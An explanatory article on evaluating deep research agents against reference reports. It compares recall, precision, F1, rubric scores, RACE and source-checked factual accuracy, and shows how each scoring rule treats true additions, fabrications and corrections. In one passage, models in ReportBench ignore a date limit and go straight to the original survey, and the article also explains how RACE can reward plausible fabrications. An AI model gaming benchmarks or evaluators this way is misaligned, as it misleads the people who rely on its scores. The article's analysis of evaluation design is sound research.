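# Crediting correct findings that a reference report does not contain

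## How a reference report becomes a score, and what falls outside it

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a broad question, searches many sources over many steps, and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. Nobody can look up the right answer to a broad question, so evaluators often grade the agent's report against a reference report, which an expert or a model has written on the same question and which they treat as the standard. Developers also use these grades as rewards when they train an agent. But an agent may find something true and useful that isn't in the reference report, either because its author missed it or because it came out after the report was finished, and comparing the two reports offers no obvious way to credit that finding.

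### Why the reports have no answer key

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that plan an investigation, search and read, and reason again as new evidence appears. They give concise answers to objective questions and write structured reports with citations for open ones.

Short answers are easy to grade. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which material has a certain band gap and dislocation density, where the only correct answer is "Gallium nitride". A program can check such answers millions of times, which is why training on these questions has gone so well. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, rewarded a model for final answers that matched the known ones and did not grade its reasoning.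 The model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Another example from Sharma and colleagues is a request to analyse the environmental, economic and political factors that affect renewable energy adoption in Asia. Two competent reports might choose different countries and sources and have hardly a sentence in common. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, consider it "almost impossible" to establish a definitive ground truth for questions like this. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, face the same problem in training, where no program can verify the reward without a ground truth and human grading of every report costs too much.

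An evaluator can ask a language model, called a judge, to score a report without a reference. When Du and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, the scores were uniformly high and hid real differences in quality. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) add in *DEER* that a judge may lack the subject knowledge to notice a misread result or a leap in logic. They had experts write checkable statements of what an adequate report on each question should cover. A reference report helps with both problems by giving the judge something to compare with and knowledge it may lack, but the reference may still be incomplete.

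### From reference to score

The evaluator first breaks the reference into reference points, which are facts, arguments or sources small enough to look for individually. DeepResearch Bench II, one of the benchmarks used in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) from Meituan's LongCat team, has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria drawn from expert articles, or about 71 per task. ResearchQA, as *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, covers 21,400 questions with about 7.5 criteria each, many of them from published survey papers. *ReportBench* (2025) checks which entries in an expert survey's bibliography the agent also cites.

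A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. The criteria need not come from a single document. Sharma and colleagues had people write 20 to 43 criteria for each prompt, with weights from −5 to 5; the negative weights penalize mistakes that the writers could foresee. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, start from a topic, have a model split it into ever finer sub-questions backed by retrieved documents, and turn the finest ones into criteria. They do this because a model that writes criteria from the question alone may miss important aspects that the evidence could address. But their tree of sub-questions is also limited, to a maximum depth of three.

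Some developers check that an agent could have found the facts a criterion requires. For training rubrics built from review articles, the LongCat team searches the web with the original article excluded, and revises or drops any factual criterion that the remaining pages do not fully support. This check does not help an agent get credit for correct facts that the review article left out.

The next step is matching, in which a judge decides whether the report meets each criterion. Some evaluators allow only yes or no, while others give partial credit. The judge in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) returns 0, 0.5 or 1 for absent, partial or complete coverage, and the one in *DEEPRUBRIC* uses a scale from 0 to 4. These decisions are fairly consistent, though far from exact. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two judges make the same 81,469 yes-or-no decisions, and the judges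 agreed on 85.4% of them. One judge gave a yes 56% of the time and the other 48%, so their average report scores differed by 8 points out of 100, but they ranked the agents in almost the same order.

Suppose a reference report has 20 points. Report A makes 15 claims, 12 of which each match a different reference point. Recall, the share of reference points that the report covers, is 12/20, or 0.60. Precision against the reference, the share of the report's claims that match a reference point, is 12/15, or 0.80.

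*ReportBench* computes precision and recall for citations. OpenAI's agent scored 0.385 on precision and 0.033 on recall, with about ten references per report. The low recall is unsurprising, since ten references can cover only a little of a long bibliography. *ReportBench* describes precision as the proportion of cited references that are relevant, but it counts a reference as relevant only if it appears in the survey's own bibliography, so a good paper that the survey missed counts as irrelevant.

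With a weighted rubric the sum looks slightly different. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, use

$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k J_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $J_k$ is the judge's verdict on it: 0, 0.5 or 1. Negative weights enter the top of the fraction and stay out of the bottom, so a report that meets every positive criterion and commits none of the listed faults scores exactly 1. If all the weights are equal and positive, each criterion is one reference point and the judge says only yes or no, the formula reduces to recall.

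Du and colleagues instead have a judge grade both reports on the same criteria. The final score is the agent's total divided by the sum of the two totals, so 0.50 means the two reports did equally well. The original reference reports came from Google's Gemini agent as of April 2025. Sharma and colleagues object that it is circular to let models write both the criteria and the reference. A second, newer concern is that LongCat's system scored 55.25 out of 100 on this benchmark, so overall the judge rated its reports above the references meant to set the standard.

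### From score to training signal

In training, the score becomes a reward. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that a reasoning model graded the agent's training answers, using known answers where they existed and rubrics for more open-ended tasks. The rubric score may be only part of the reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC* it makes up half, and the rest depends on format, citation quality and use of the search tools.

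The model in training is a policy, in the sense of a rule for choosing what to search for and what to write. One complete attempt at a question, from the first search to the finished report, is a rollout. A common way to turn rewards into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy produces several rollouts for the same question, the judge scores each one, and the training program computes for each an advantage, which measures how much better that rollout did than the others:

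$$a_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the reward is recall and four rollouts cover 8, 12, 12 and 16 of the 20 reference points. The rewards are 0.40, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. The advantages are then −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the 16-point rollout more likely and the 8-point rollout less likely, while the two 12-point rollouts don't push the policy in either direction. The advantages don't reflect how hard the question was. They would be the same if every rollout had covered two more points, so the policy learns only from differences between rollouts that affect their rewards.

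This kind of reward does not require GRPO. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) uses PPO, an older algorithm, and its reward also comes from a judge that grades the finished report against a rubric fixed in advance.

### What falls outside the reference

An addition is a claim, source or analysis in the scored report that matches no reference point. The more a reference leaves out, the more additions are possible, and Wang and colleagues provide one of the few measurements of how much one reference omits. They sorted 3,079 Chinese financial research reports into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate, and collected the analytical questions that recur within each type, such as which capabilities set a firm apart from its peers and whether the advantage can last. In the median type, an individual report addressed 54% of the questions. One randomly chosen report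 per type covered 51% of the full set of questions, three per type covered 79%, and ten covered 96%.

The choice of report also affected which agent ranked first. When Wang and colleagues scored ten agents on only the questions found in one report per type, the leading agent changed in 24% of draws, compared with 7% when they used the same number of randomly chosen questions.

These figures probably overstate what a typical reference misses. The reports within a type concern different firms, so a question that one analyst skipped may not have applied to that firm. Reports on individual companies covered 73% of their type's questions and retrospective reviews only 33%, which suggests that genre accounts for some of the omissions. The study also covers only Chinese-language financial research, and it counts kinds of analysis, so it does not directly measure missing facts. Still, each of these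 professional reports reflects one analyst's choice among the questions that analysts in the field regularly ask.

Additions differ greatly in value. Imagine a question about how well a migraine drug works, and a reference that rests on two trials. An agent's report might contain any of five things that the reference lacks:

- **A true and relevant new fact.** A third trial found a side effect that the reference never mentions.
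- **A newer source that supersedes the reference.** The investigators of one of the two trials have since published a correction with a smaller effect.
- **A better analysis of the same facts.** The two trials measured different outcomes, so the reference's comparison of them does not hold.
- **A true but irrelevant fact.** The manufacturer moved its headquarters in 1998.
- **A false claim.** The report cites a trial that never took place.

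A matcher that compares a report only with the list of reference points records no match in all five cases, because the list doesn't establish whether an unlisted claim is true or relevant to the question. The correction to the trial is treated worse than the other four, because a report that gives the new figure in place of the old one also loses the reference point for the old figure.

The judge's task is to decide whether the report meets criterion $k$, and the correct decision does not depend on what else the report contains. The judge is a language model and could sometimes use its own knowledge to recognise a good finding, but that would not change the correct decision. Its knowledge also would not help with a trial published after its training ended. Negative criteria catch some false claims, but only those that the rubric's author foresaw.

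Wang and colleagues tested part of this by lengthening each of 30 reports by 40% with text from an unrelated field. Compared with a plain re-scoring, the scores moved by about one point under either judge, too little to distinguish from no change. This is the right outcome for padding. They did not test adding relevant findings, but a finding that answers no listed question also has no checkpoint under which to earn credit.

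OpenAI met a more serious version of this problem in a test of how often its agent made things up. The company asked the agent short factual questions about well-known people and compared its replies with a stored answer key. OpenAI found that the key was sometimes out of date, so the test had counted some correct replies as hallucinations. For example, the agent might correctly name more of someone's children than the key listed.

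To tell the five kinds apart, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the reference. A verifier is a system that decides whether such evidence supports a claim. Han and colleagues built one that checks a report's claims against external sources. Verified precision is the share of a report's claims that a verifier finds supported, whether or not the reference contains them. A claim can pass this check and still be irrelevant, as the one about the manufacturer's change of address would.

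Report B is report A plus five true, relevant findings that are missing from the reference. It makes 20 claims, and the same 12 match the reference. Its recall is still 0.60, but its precision against the reference falls from 0.80 to 0.60, even though anyone who wanted to know about the drug would prefer B. Both scores would be the same if the five findings were made up.

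## What each scoring rule pays for a correct addition

Report B, which has five true additions, can score lower than report A, the same, or higher, depending on the scoring rule. The rules differ in whether they count unmatched claims and, if so, what the judge compares those claims with.

### Recall and rubric pass rates

Let $M$ be the number of reference points that a report covers, $N$ the number of points in the reference, and $C$ the number of claims in the report. Recall is

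$$R=\frac{M}{N}$$

and both reports get 12/20, or 0.60. $C$ doesn't appear in the formula, so B's additions earn nothing and cost nothing. The result would be the same if B had fifty of them.

*DRBench* (Abaskohi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses recall to test research inside a company. Abaskohi and colleagues created emails, chats, spreadsheets and slide decks for several fictional companies. In these files they hid facts that help answer a question, such as how the company should comply with a new standard, and distractors, which are plausible facts irrelevant to the question. The 100 tasks have 1,093 reference points, some from public web pages. A judge compares each finding in the agent's report with the reference points and ignores any finding that matches none of them. An unmatched finding might still be useful, but Abaskohi and colleagues consider judging this "inherently subjective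 and difficult to automate".

One scored example concerns a fictional retailer whose loyalty accounts covered 85% of its transactions as of the second quarter of 2024. An agent running on GPT-5 reported the figure with its date and added that this left a gap of 15%. It got full marks for the match but no credit for the inference. The judge gave zero to an agent running on Llama 3.1, which left out the date and added that the 85% gave the retailer a solid basis for personalized marketing.

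An agent could get perfect recall by copying every file into its report. To prevent this, the judge in *DRBench* reads only the first $k$ findings, where $k$ is the number of reference points plus five. With 20 reference points the limit would be 25, which leaves room for everything in A and B. In a longer report, however, additions can lower recall. If a report opened with ten true additions and then covered all 20 reference points, the judge would stop before the last five reference points, and recall would fall from 1.00 to 0.75. Abaskohi and colleagues consider the cutoff essential against copying but acknowledge that it limits how well they can measure useful discoveries.

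Instead of precision, they measure the share of distractors that the agent leaves out. This penalizes additions less, because a finding on neither list has no effect. It works only because they wrote the irrelevant facts themselves, and nobody has a list of all the irrelevant facts an agent might find on the open web.

A good addition can also raise the score slightly through factuality, the share of findings that the cited sources support. The overall score is the harmonic mean of recall, distractor avoidance, factuality and a rating of the report's quality, so the lowest of the four affects it most. OpenAI's agent had 42% recall and 84% factuality, so one more point of recall would have raised its overall score about four times as much as one more point of factuality.

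A rubric pass rate works like recall when each criterion asks for one specific fact. In DeepResearch Bench II, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the judge passes a criterion only if the report contains the required fact or inference, and numbers must match explicitly. The task score is the share of criteria the report meets, and the benchmark averages these scores over all tasks. A and B would again both get 0.60.

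The LongCat team describes one task from this benchmark, a request for a review of portfolio management with AI. A component of their system that critiques research plans flagged the omission of Deep Portfolio Theory, a machine-learning approach to choosing how much of each asset to hold, and the final report included a passage on it. The report's score was lowered because it missed several items that the criteria required, including CPPI, a technique for limiting a portfolio's losses. The passage on Deep Portfolio Theory could raise the score only if one of the criteria required it.

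Pass rates start to differ from recall when the criteria are more general. *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, for example, has 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts, and some of them concern synthesis or needs the user didn't state. Suppose one of the eight criteria that report A fails asks for "evidence on side effects". Report B's new trial, which found a side effect, could meet it, raising B's score to 13/20, or 0.65. If the rubric instead had a negative criterion, with a weight of −1, for material that goes beyond the question, and the judge applied it to B's additions, B would get 11/20, or 0.55. A rubric can therefore reward, ignore or penalize additions, depending on wording that its author chose before seeing report B.

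### Precision and F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision against the reference:

$$P=\frac{M}{C},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2M}{C+N}$$

Precision falls from 0.80 for report A to 0.60 for report B, and F1 falls from 24/35 (0.686) to 24/40 (0.600). Each unmatched claim raises $C$ without changing $M$, so an addition always lowers both scores, even if it is true and important.

Under this formula, including a claim raises an agent's expected F1 only if the claim's probability $p$ of matching a new reference point exceeds $M/(C+N)$, which is half the current F1. For report A, this threshold is 12/35, or about 0.34. Since $p$ depends on whether the reference contains the claim, an agent could be 99% sure that a claim is true and still lower its expected score by including it, if the agent thought the reference had only a 25% chance of containing that claim.

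To compute citation precision, *ReportBench* uses a language model to pick out the links in a report that lead to scholarly articles, then searches for the articles' titles in the survey's bibliography, which has 153 entries on average. Google's Gemini agent cited about 32 sources per report with a precision of 0.145, while OpenAI's agent cited about ten with a precision of 0.385. Multiplying these averages gives roughly five matches per report for Gemini and four for OpenAI. *ReportBench* concludes that Gemini's agent cites too much.

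About 27 of the Gemini agent's sources in a typical report matched nothing. They may have belonged in the report, but the overlap can't establish that, so someone would have to read them to judge.

Each prompt limits citations to papers from before the survey's last update, so citing a newer paper would break the instructions as well as lower precision. This makes the comparison with the survey fairer, but it also means the benchmark can't reward an agent for finding a source that supersedes the survey.

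Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, score claims together with the evidence for them. Their 100 tasks include finding a material with certain measured properties and listing all the animated films that meet several conditions. Leaving out optional weights, their precision is

$$P=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}s(A_i)\,P(A_i)$$

where $s(A_i)$ is normally 1 if claim $A_i$ agrees with the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and $P(A_i)$ is the precision of the details that support the claim. A claim with no supporting details has $P(A_i)=1$. Recall uses a similar sum and divides it by the number of claims in the reference.

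Under this rule, a correct material with the wrong source paper scores zero. Java and colleagues want to stop a model from scoring well by recalling answers it didn't research. It is hard to get both the material and the paper right. On the materials tasks, OpenAI's agent had an F1 of 0.735 for the papers alone and 0.504 for the materials alone, but only 0.314 for the two together. Correct additions can also score zero, because the rule gives no credit for a correct material with a good source paper that the reference doesn't list. Their stricter variant uses the lowest claim score instead of the average, so a single unmatched claim reduces the whole answer's precision to zero.

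Java and colleagues recognize that their precision can count a correct claim as wrong when the reference lacks it. They therefore checked by hand all the claims that the tested agents had made, added the correct ones to the reference, and only then computed the scores. If they did this for reports A and B, the reference would grow from 20 points to 25. Assuming that A's three unmatched claims are wrong, the scores would change as follows:

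| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A, original reference | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.686 |
| Report B, original reference | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Report A, expanded reference | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.600 |
| Report B, expanded reference | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.756 |

B now comes out ahead, and A's recall falls because it lacks the five new points. But the correction covers only findings that someone has checked, so an agent tested later will lose precision for its own new findings until people check those too. The tasks also suit this kind of correction because a film either meets the stated conditions or doesn't, and the finished lists have between 8 and 30 items. For the question about the migraine drug, the people checking would also have to agree on which true findings belong in the reference.

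### Checking claims against their sources

*DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combines measures that treat additions differently. Each of its 100 tasks comes with files from a volunteer and a fixed collection of saved web pages, and the agent has to use both to write its report. Some of the pages contain the evidence the agent needs, while others are outdated, one-sided or irrelevant. The largest version has about 466 pages per task.

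Their information recall is the share of reference points that a report covers in full. The judge can mark a point as half covered, but the final calculation counts this as zero. For sources they use citation coverage:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|D_{\text{required}}\cap D_{\text{cited}}|}{|D_{\text{required}}|}$$

Here $D_{\text{required}}$ is the set of documents an agent needs for the answer, and $D_{\text{cited}}$ is the set it cites. Citing an extra source does not affect coverage, but in *ReportBench* it would lower precision.

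Factual accuracy is the only measure here that can directly reward an addition. A language model extracts every pair of a claim and its source from the agent's report, and the score is the share of pairs in which the source supports the claim, whether or not the claim matches the reference. Suppose each claim has one source. If the sources in report A support the 12 claims that match the reference but not the other three, A scores 12/15, or 0.80. If the sources for B's five additions also support them, B scores 17/20, or 0.85.

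Xie and colleagues average six measures, so five points on one of them add only 0.8 points out of 100 to the overall score. For comparison, when they ran three models three times each, the standard deviation of a model's overall score was between 0.83 and 1.33. A report would gain as much from five irrelevant facts, such as the date the drug's manufacturer moved its headquarters, as long as a source supported each one.

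The closed collection limits which additions an agent can make. An agent has no source to cite for a new trial that appears in neither the volunteer's files nor the saved pages. Xie and colleagues also chose tasks that leave little room for alternative answers. Of 280 candidates, they dropped 105 because the question was ambiguous or had no unique solution within the collection, and 75 because they were too easy. To test whether the other pages held useful information, they then removed the pages with the necessary evidence. The agents did about as badly as they did with no pages at all, which suggests there was little else to find. However, recall and citation coverage would not have counted a useful fact outside the reference.

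In another test on the English tasks, two models searched the live web. For Qwen3-235B, recall of the points from the web pages rose from 33.2% to 38.5%, while citation coverage fell from 36.3% to 28.0%. This may be because the model found some of the same facts on pages outside the required set. It would then get credit for each fact but none for the source, even if the source was just as good. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall also rose and citation coverage also fell, but each changed by less than two points.

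### Comparing two whole reports

Du and colleagues grade a report side by side with the reference, a method they call RACE. They do not divide the reference into points, so an addition can raise the score without matching one.

First, a language model removes the citations, footnotes and reference lists from the agent's report, because long citations can interfere with the judge's scoring. The judge then uses the question to assign weights to comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and the program averages the weights. For an example question about investing in suburban charging stations for electric cars, the weights are 0.35 for insight, 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.15 for readability.

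Next, the judge writes criteria for each of these four dimensions, with weights that add up to 1 within the dimension. For a question about remote work and commercial property, one example criterion is whether the report examines differences between major US cities. The judge writes the criteria from the question alone, so they can cover topics that the reference leaves out.

Finally, the judge compares the two reports on each criterion and gives each a mark from 0 to 10. If $s_{d,k}(R)$ is the mark of report $R$ on criterion $k$ of dimension $d$, $w_{d,k}$ is the weight of the criterion and $W_d$ the weight of the dimension, then

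$$T(R)=\sum_d W_d\sum_k w_{d,k}\,s_{d,k}(R),\qquad \text{score}=\frac{T(\text{agent})}{T(\text{agent})+T(\text{reference})}$$

The RACE scores for reports A and B depend on the judge's marks. Suppose the reference gets a total of 8 and A gets 7. A's score is then 7/(7 + 8), or 46.7 out of 100. If B's additions raise its total to 7.5, B gets 48.4. The direct comparison can also help B. When B describes a third trial, the judge may notice that the reference has only two and give the reference a lower mark for comprehensiveness. If that reduced the reference's total to 7.5, B would get 50.0.

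A fabricated trial could have the same effect. The judge gets no citations for B, no other evidence, and no instruction to check facts. It may recognize an implausible claim, but a plausible one can earn marks for comprehensiveness or insight. Du and colleagues check citations in a separate procedure called FACT, but its results don't enter the RACE score.

A single addition usually moves the total only slightly. For example, a criterion might have a weight of 0.20 within insight, which has a weight of 0.35. If a new finding raises the mark on that criterion from 7 to 9, the report's total goes up by 0.14. A report that was level with the reference at 8 would then rise from 50.0 to 50.4. Even that can affect a ranking, since the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* puts its system only 0.30 ahead of ChatGPT's research agent.

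Additions can also make a report harder to read, which lowers its RACE score. LongCat's system scored 56.48 for insight and 49.96 for readability, and its developers acknowledge that its reports can be long, dense or repetitive.

No mark can exceed 10, so the highest possible score depends on the reference's mark. If the reference gets 7, a perfect report scores 10/17, or 58.8. The maximum falls to 55.6 if the reference gets 8, and to 52.6 if it gets 9. A better reference therefore leaves less room to reward a report for going beyond it. Each criterion is also capped, so a report that already has 10 for its coverage of side effects can't gain anything there from one more finding.

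LongCat scored 55.25 with GPT-5.5 at its medium setting as the judge, which means that its total was about 1.23 times the reference's. If the reference got 8, LongCat's reports got about 9.9 and could hardly have scored higher. If the reference got 7, they got about 8.6, which would leave considerable room. (These figures are approximate because the benchmark computes the ratio for each task and then averages over tasks.) Readers can't tell which is true from the published score alone. On September 14, 2026, the top three entries on the official leaderboard had 55.99, 55.78 and 55.12, which might mean that the best systems are similar or that the scale leaves little room to separate them.

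Scores from different years may not be directly comparable, because the judge changed. OpenAI's agent scored 46.98 in the original study, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, and 47.84 on the leaderboard that uses GPT-5.5.

Du and colleagues tested whether the reference helps the judge. They took 50 Chinese tasks with reports from four agents and had three experts score the reports on each task. For each pair of reports, they then compared the judge's preference with the experts' average preference:

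| Method | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| RACE | 71.33% |
| RACE with the two reports in reverse order | 69.56% |
| RACE with the same fixed criteria for every task | 68.33% |
| RACE without the reference | 66.56% |
| A simple request for an overall score | 58.89% |

The experts agreed with one another 68.44% of the time. Removing the reference lowered agreement by 4.8 percentage points, or about 14 of the 300 pairs. This is some evidence that a comparison helps the judge, but the effect is modest, and reversing the order of the reports lowered agreement by more than a third as much. Criteria seem to matter more than the reference, since adding them to a simple request raised agreement by 7.7 points even without a reference.

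The experiment provides little evidence on whether RACE rewards the right additions. It measures overall preferences, and the experts may not have checked many facts. They spent about an hour and a half on the four reports for each task, or about 22 minutes per report, while Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review of one report takes 30 to 60 minutes. A fabricated finding that impressed both the experts and the judge would have increased the measured agreement.

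### Why evaluators still match against a reference

The risk of rewarding fabrications is a good reason to keep using simpler rules. The next table adds a third report, identical to B except that its five additions are fabricated. Its factual accuracy scores are based on the earlier assumptions about sources and the further assumption that no source supports the fabrications. Its RACE scores are based on the earlier marks, with the reference at 8, and the assumption that the judge finds the fabrications as convincing as the true findings.

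| Rule | Report A | Report B, five true additions | Five invented additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Precision against the reference | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.686 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Factual accuracy, as in Xie and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| RACE | 46.7 | 48.4 | 48.4 |

Recall, precision and F1 treat the true and invented additions alike and reward neither. An evaluator who can't check additions may reasonably prefer these rules to RACE, especially when testing agents that can write convincingly about trials that never took place. Factual accuracy is the only rule in the table that ranks the three reports correctly, but it needs a source for every claim and a judge that reads the source correctly.

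Matching also doesn't reward padding, because irrelevant text can't raise recall and it lowers precision. But recall alone doesn't penalize an agent for including everything it finds in the hope of a match, which is why *DRBench* needs its cutoff. F1 discourages this without a cutoff, but it does so by lowering the score for every unmatched claim, including true and useful ones.

Writing a good reference takes a lot of expert time, but evaluators can reuse it for every new agent. A RACE comparison cost Du and colleagues about 13 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, while their human evaluation of 200 reports took 225 hours. Java and colleagues could check all the unmatched claims by hand because they had 100 tasks with fairly short answers. Doing the same for long reports each time a new agent appeared would be much more expensive.

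The results are also fairly repeatable. In a test on 264 findings, people agreed with the *DRBench* judge 91.3% of the time on whether the reference contained a finding. When Xie and colleagues replaced their main judge with each of three other models, the rankings of six systems barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. People would probably agree less often on whether an unexpected finding was useful, because they would first have to agree on what the reader needed to know.

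One problem with a public reference is that an agent with web access may find it. ReportBench found that models ignored the date limit and went straight to the original survey, so it added an instruction not to cite that survey. DeepResearch Bench II scores a criterion −1 if the supporting sentence cites a blocked source article.

Another argument for matching is that reference points work like exam questions. An exam covers only part of a subject, but students who answer more of its questions usually know more of the rest too. Similarly, an agent that finds more of the reference points may also find more of what the reference omits. Counting its additions would then add little to what recall already shows about its ability. This is plausible when the aim is to rank agents over many questions and each reference is a fair sample of what matters. But a single reference may not be a very good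 sample, as Wang and colleagues found with Chinese financial reports.

The exam argument also fails for agents that differ mainly in what they find outside the reference. If one agent always produced reports like A and another always produced reports like B, their recall would be equal even after a thousand questions, and the second agent's F1 would be 0.086 lower on every question.

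## When the addition contradicts the reference

Report B's five findings don't conflict with anything in the reference. A correction is harder to credit, because it can be true only if a reference point is wrong. Suppose report C differs from report A only in one of A's 12 matching claims, the effect measured in one of the migraine trials. A repeats the figure in the reference, while C gives the smaller figure that the investigators have since published. C is more accurate than A, but it matches only 11 points, so recall falls from 0.60 to 0.55, precision from 0.80 to 0.73 and F1 from 0.686 to 0.629.

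C could recover most of this loss by giving both figures and explaining that the new one replaced the old. If the judge accepts the old figure as a match, recall goes back to 0.60. The new figure then counts as an unmatched claim, so precision is 12/16, or 0.75, and F1 is 0.667. Readers might also prefer this version, since some will have seen the old figure elsewhere. However, the judge could decide that describing the old figure as wrong doesn't support that reference point.

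A reference can be wrong because the facts changed after its author finished it, as when the investigators published their correction. The author may also have missed evidence that already existed, such as a third trial in a database they didn't search. Or they may have had all the evidence but drawn a poor conclusion, for example by comparing two trials that measured different outcomes. An evaluator can often detect outdated facts by comparing dates, and missing evidence by searching again. To detect a poor conclusion, the evaluator has to follow the reasoning in both reports and decide which is better.

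### Judges that defer to the reference

Some evaluators tell the judge to side with the reference. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks models 7,500 questions about company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Three language models judge each answer, and they must rely only on the reference answer or the filings supplied with it. They label an answer partly correct if it lacks key information but is factually sound, and incorrect if it contains factual errors or contradictions.

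Jiang and colleagues define a hallucination as information that "directly contradicts the gold answer or key points". Under this definition, judges can credit additions that the reference doesn't mention, but not corrections to the reference. For example, a company might report revenue of $510 million for 2022 and restate it a year later as $480 million. If the reference answer comes from the original filing, an answer of $480 million contradicts it, so the judges should mark that answer incorrect. An answer of $510 million that also mentions a lawsuit missing from the reference doesn't contradict it and could still count as correct.

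Even additions that don't contradict the reference are only partly protected. The more detailed definitions of hallucination also cover invented figures and trends that are "absent from evidence". A judge that can check only the supplied pages, and doesn't find the lawsuit there, might label it a hallucination.

These rules make sense for testing whether a model can read a given set of filings. People checked every reference answer against the filings and recalculated its figures, so most of the answers are probably right about what the documents contain. The rules are less suitable for an agent that searches the web, because it may find a later document that replaces the one behind the reference. GPT-4.1 scored 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points lower with web search than without it on all three question types. Outside information that conflicted with the references could have caused this, but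 so could distracting search results.

The three judges' combined labels agreed with human labels about 89% to 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the judges can compare an answer with a reference. It provides little evidence about errors in the references, because the questions in this test came with the same reference answers.

### Judges that trust their memory

A judge may not follow an instruction to defer to the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving false references to 13 language-model judges. They took short questions from four datasets and replaced the known answers with random answers of the same type or plausible alternatives written by GPT-5. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the original answer was Gianluigi Buffon. The random replacement was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and the plausible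 one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. Lee and colleagues kept only replacements that all 13 judges had identified as incorrect.

For each question, they generated two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. Each judge graded both candidates against both references. The correct grade depended only on whether the candidate matched the reference supplied. When that reference was false, a judge that followed it would therefore be 100% accurate, and one that graded by the truth would be 0% accurate.

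The largest drops were on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows the accuracy of five of the judges. Its first column of figures comes from the questions used for the random replacements.

| Judge | Original reference | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
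| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

The judges' most common error was rejecting a candidate that matched the false reference. Qwen-2.5-72B's 35.1% implies that it also accepted the true answer, against the reference, at least 30% of the time, even if it rejected every candidate that matched the reference.

These results suggest that judges would usually mark report C's correction wrong. Errors in real references are usually plausible, and the judges mostly followed false references that were plausible. GPT-5 followed them in at least 98% of its decisions on every dataset, although it had identified them all as incorrect. This makes it an excellent judge by the standard of this test, but it also means that GPT-5 would almost always mark a true correction wrong. A judge that overrode the false replacements might also accept a correction that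 the reference lacks.

The judges also deferred most on facts that change quickly. In one dataset, which labels questions by how often their answers change, false references lowered accuracy least on the fast-changing ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges had weaker knowledge of these facts. But references also go out of date soonest on these facts. When the replacement was a person, the judges resisted it more if the person was famous. Neither tendency is likely to help much with a correction to a little-known migraine trial.

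In another test, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the false reference. The judge's accuracy was nearly the same with this reference as with the original. The original conflicted with the judge's own answer, so a conflict alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a judge override a reference. The judge probably also has to be confident in its answer, and a confident answer can be out of date. If someone corrected the reference on the migraine drug, a judge that was confident in the old figure might mark C wrong for matching the new one.

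Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. With GPT-4o as the judge and random replacements on SciQ, accuracy was 48.7 percentage points lower with the false reference than with the original. More direct instructions reduced the gap to 34.1 points, while asking the judge to reason step by step increased it to 66.2. With plausible replacements, step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap on all four datasets. These prompts are meant to make the judge follow the reference more closely, so C would still get the lower score even if one worked perfectly.

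The experiment used short questions with one answer each, and the false references were artificial. Judges may behave differently when they read a long report that argues for its correction and cites a source. Still, to credit C from memory, a judge would have to recall the investigators' correction and favor it over the reference. Even then, the evaluator would have no evidence to check.

### How much experts miss

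How often references are wrong matters as much as how judges treat them. Systematic reviews offer some of the best evidence because researchers follow a written protocol to find and assess every study that meets stated conditions. If these reviews have gaps, an expert report written in a few days probably has more.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) describes otto-SR, a system that screens articles and extracts their data. Its developers used it to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence. They estimated that the original authors had probably missed a median of two eligible studies per review, and that the system had wrongly excluded a median of zero.

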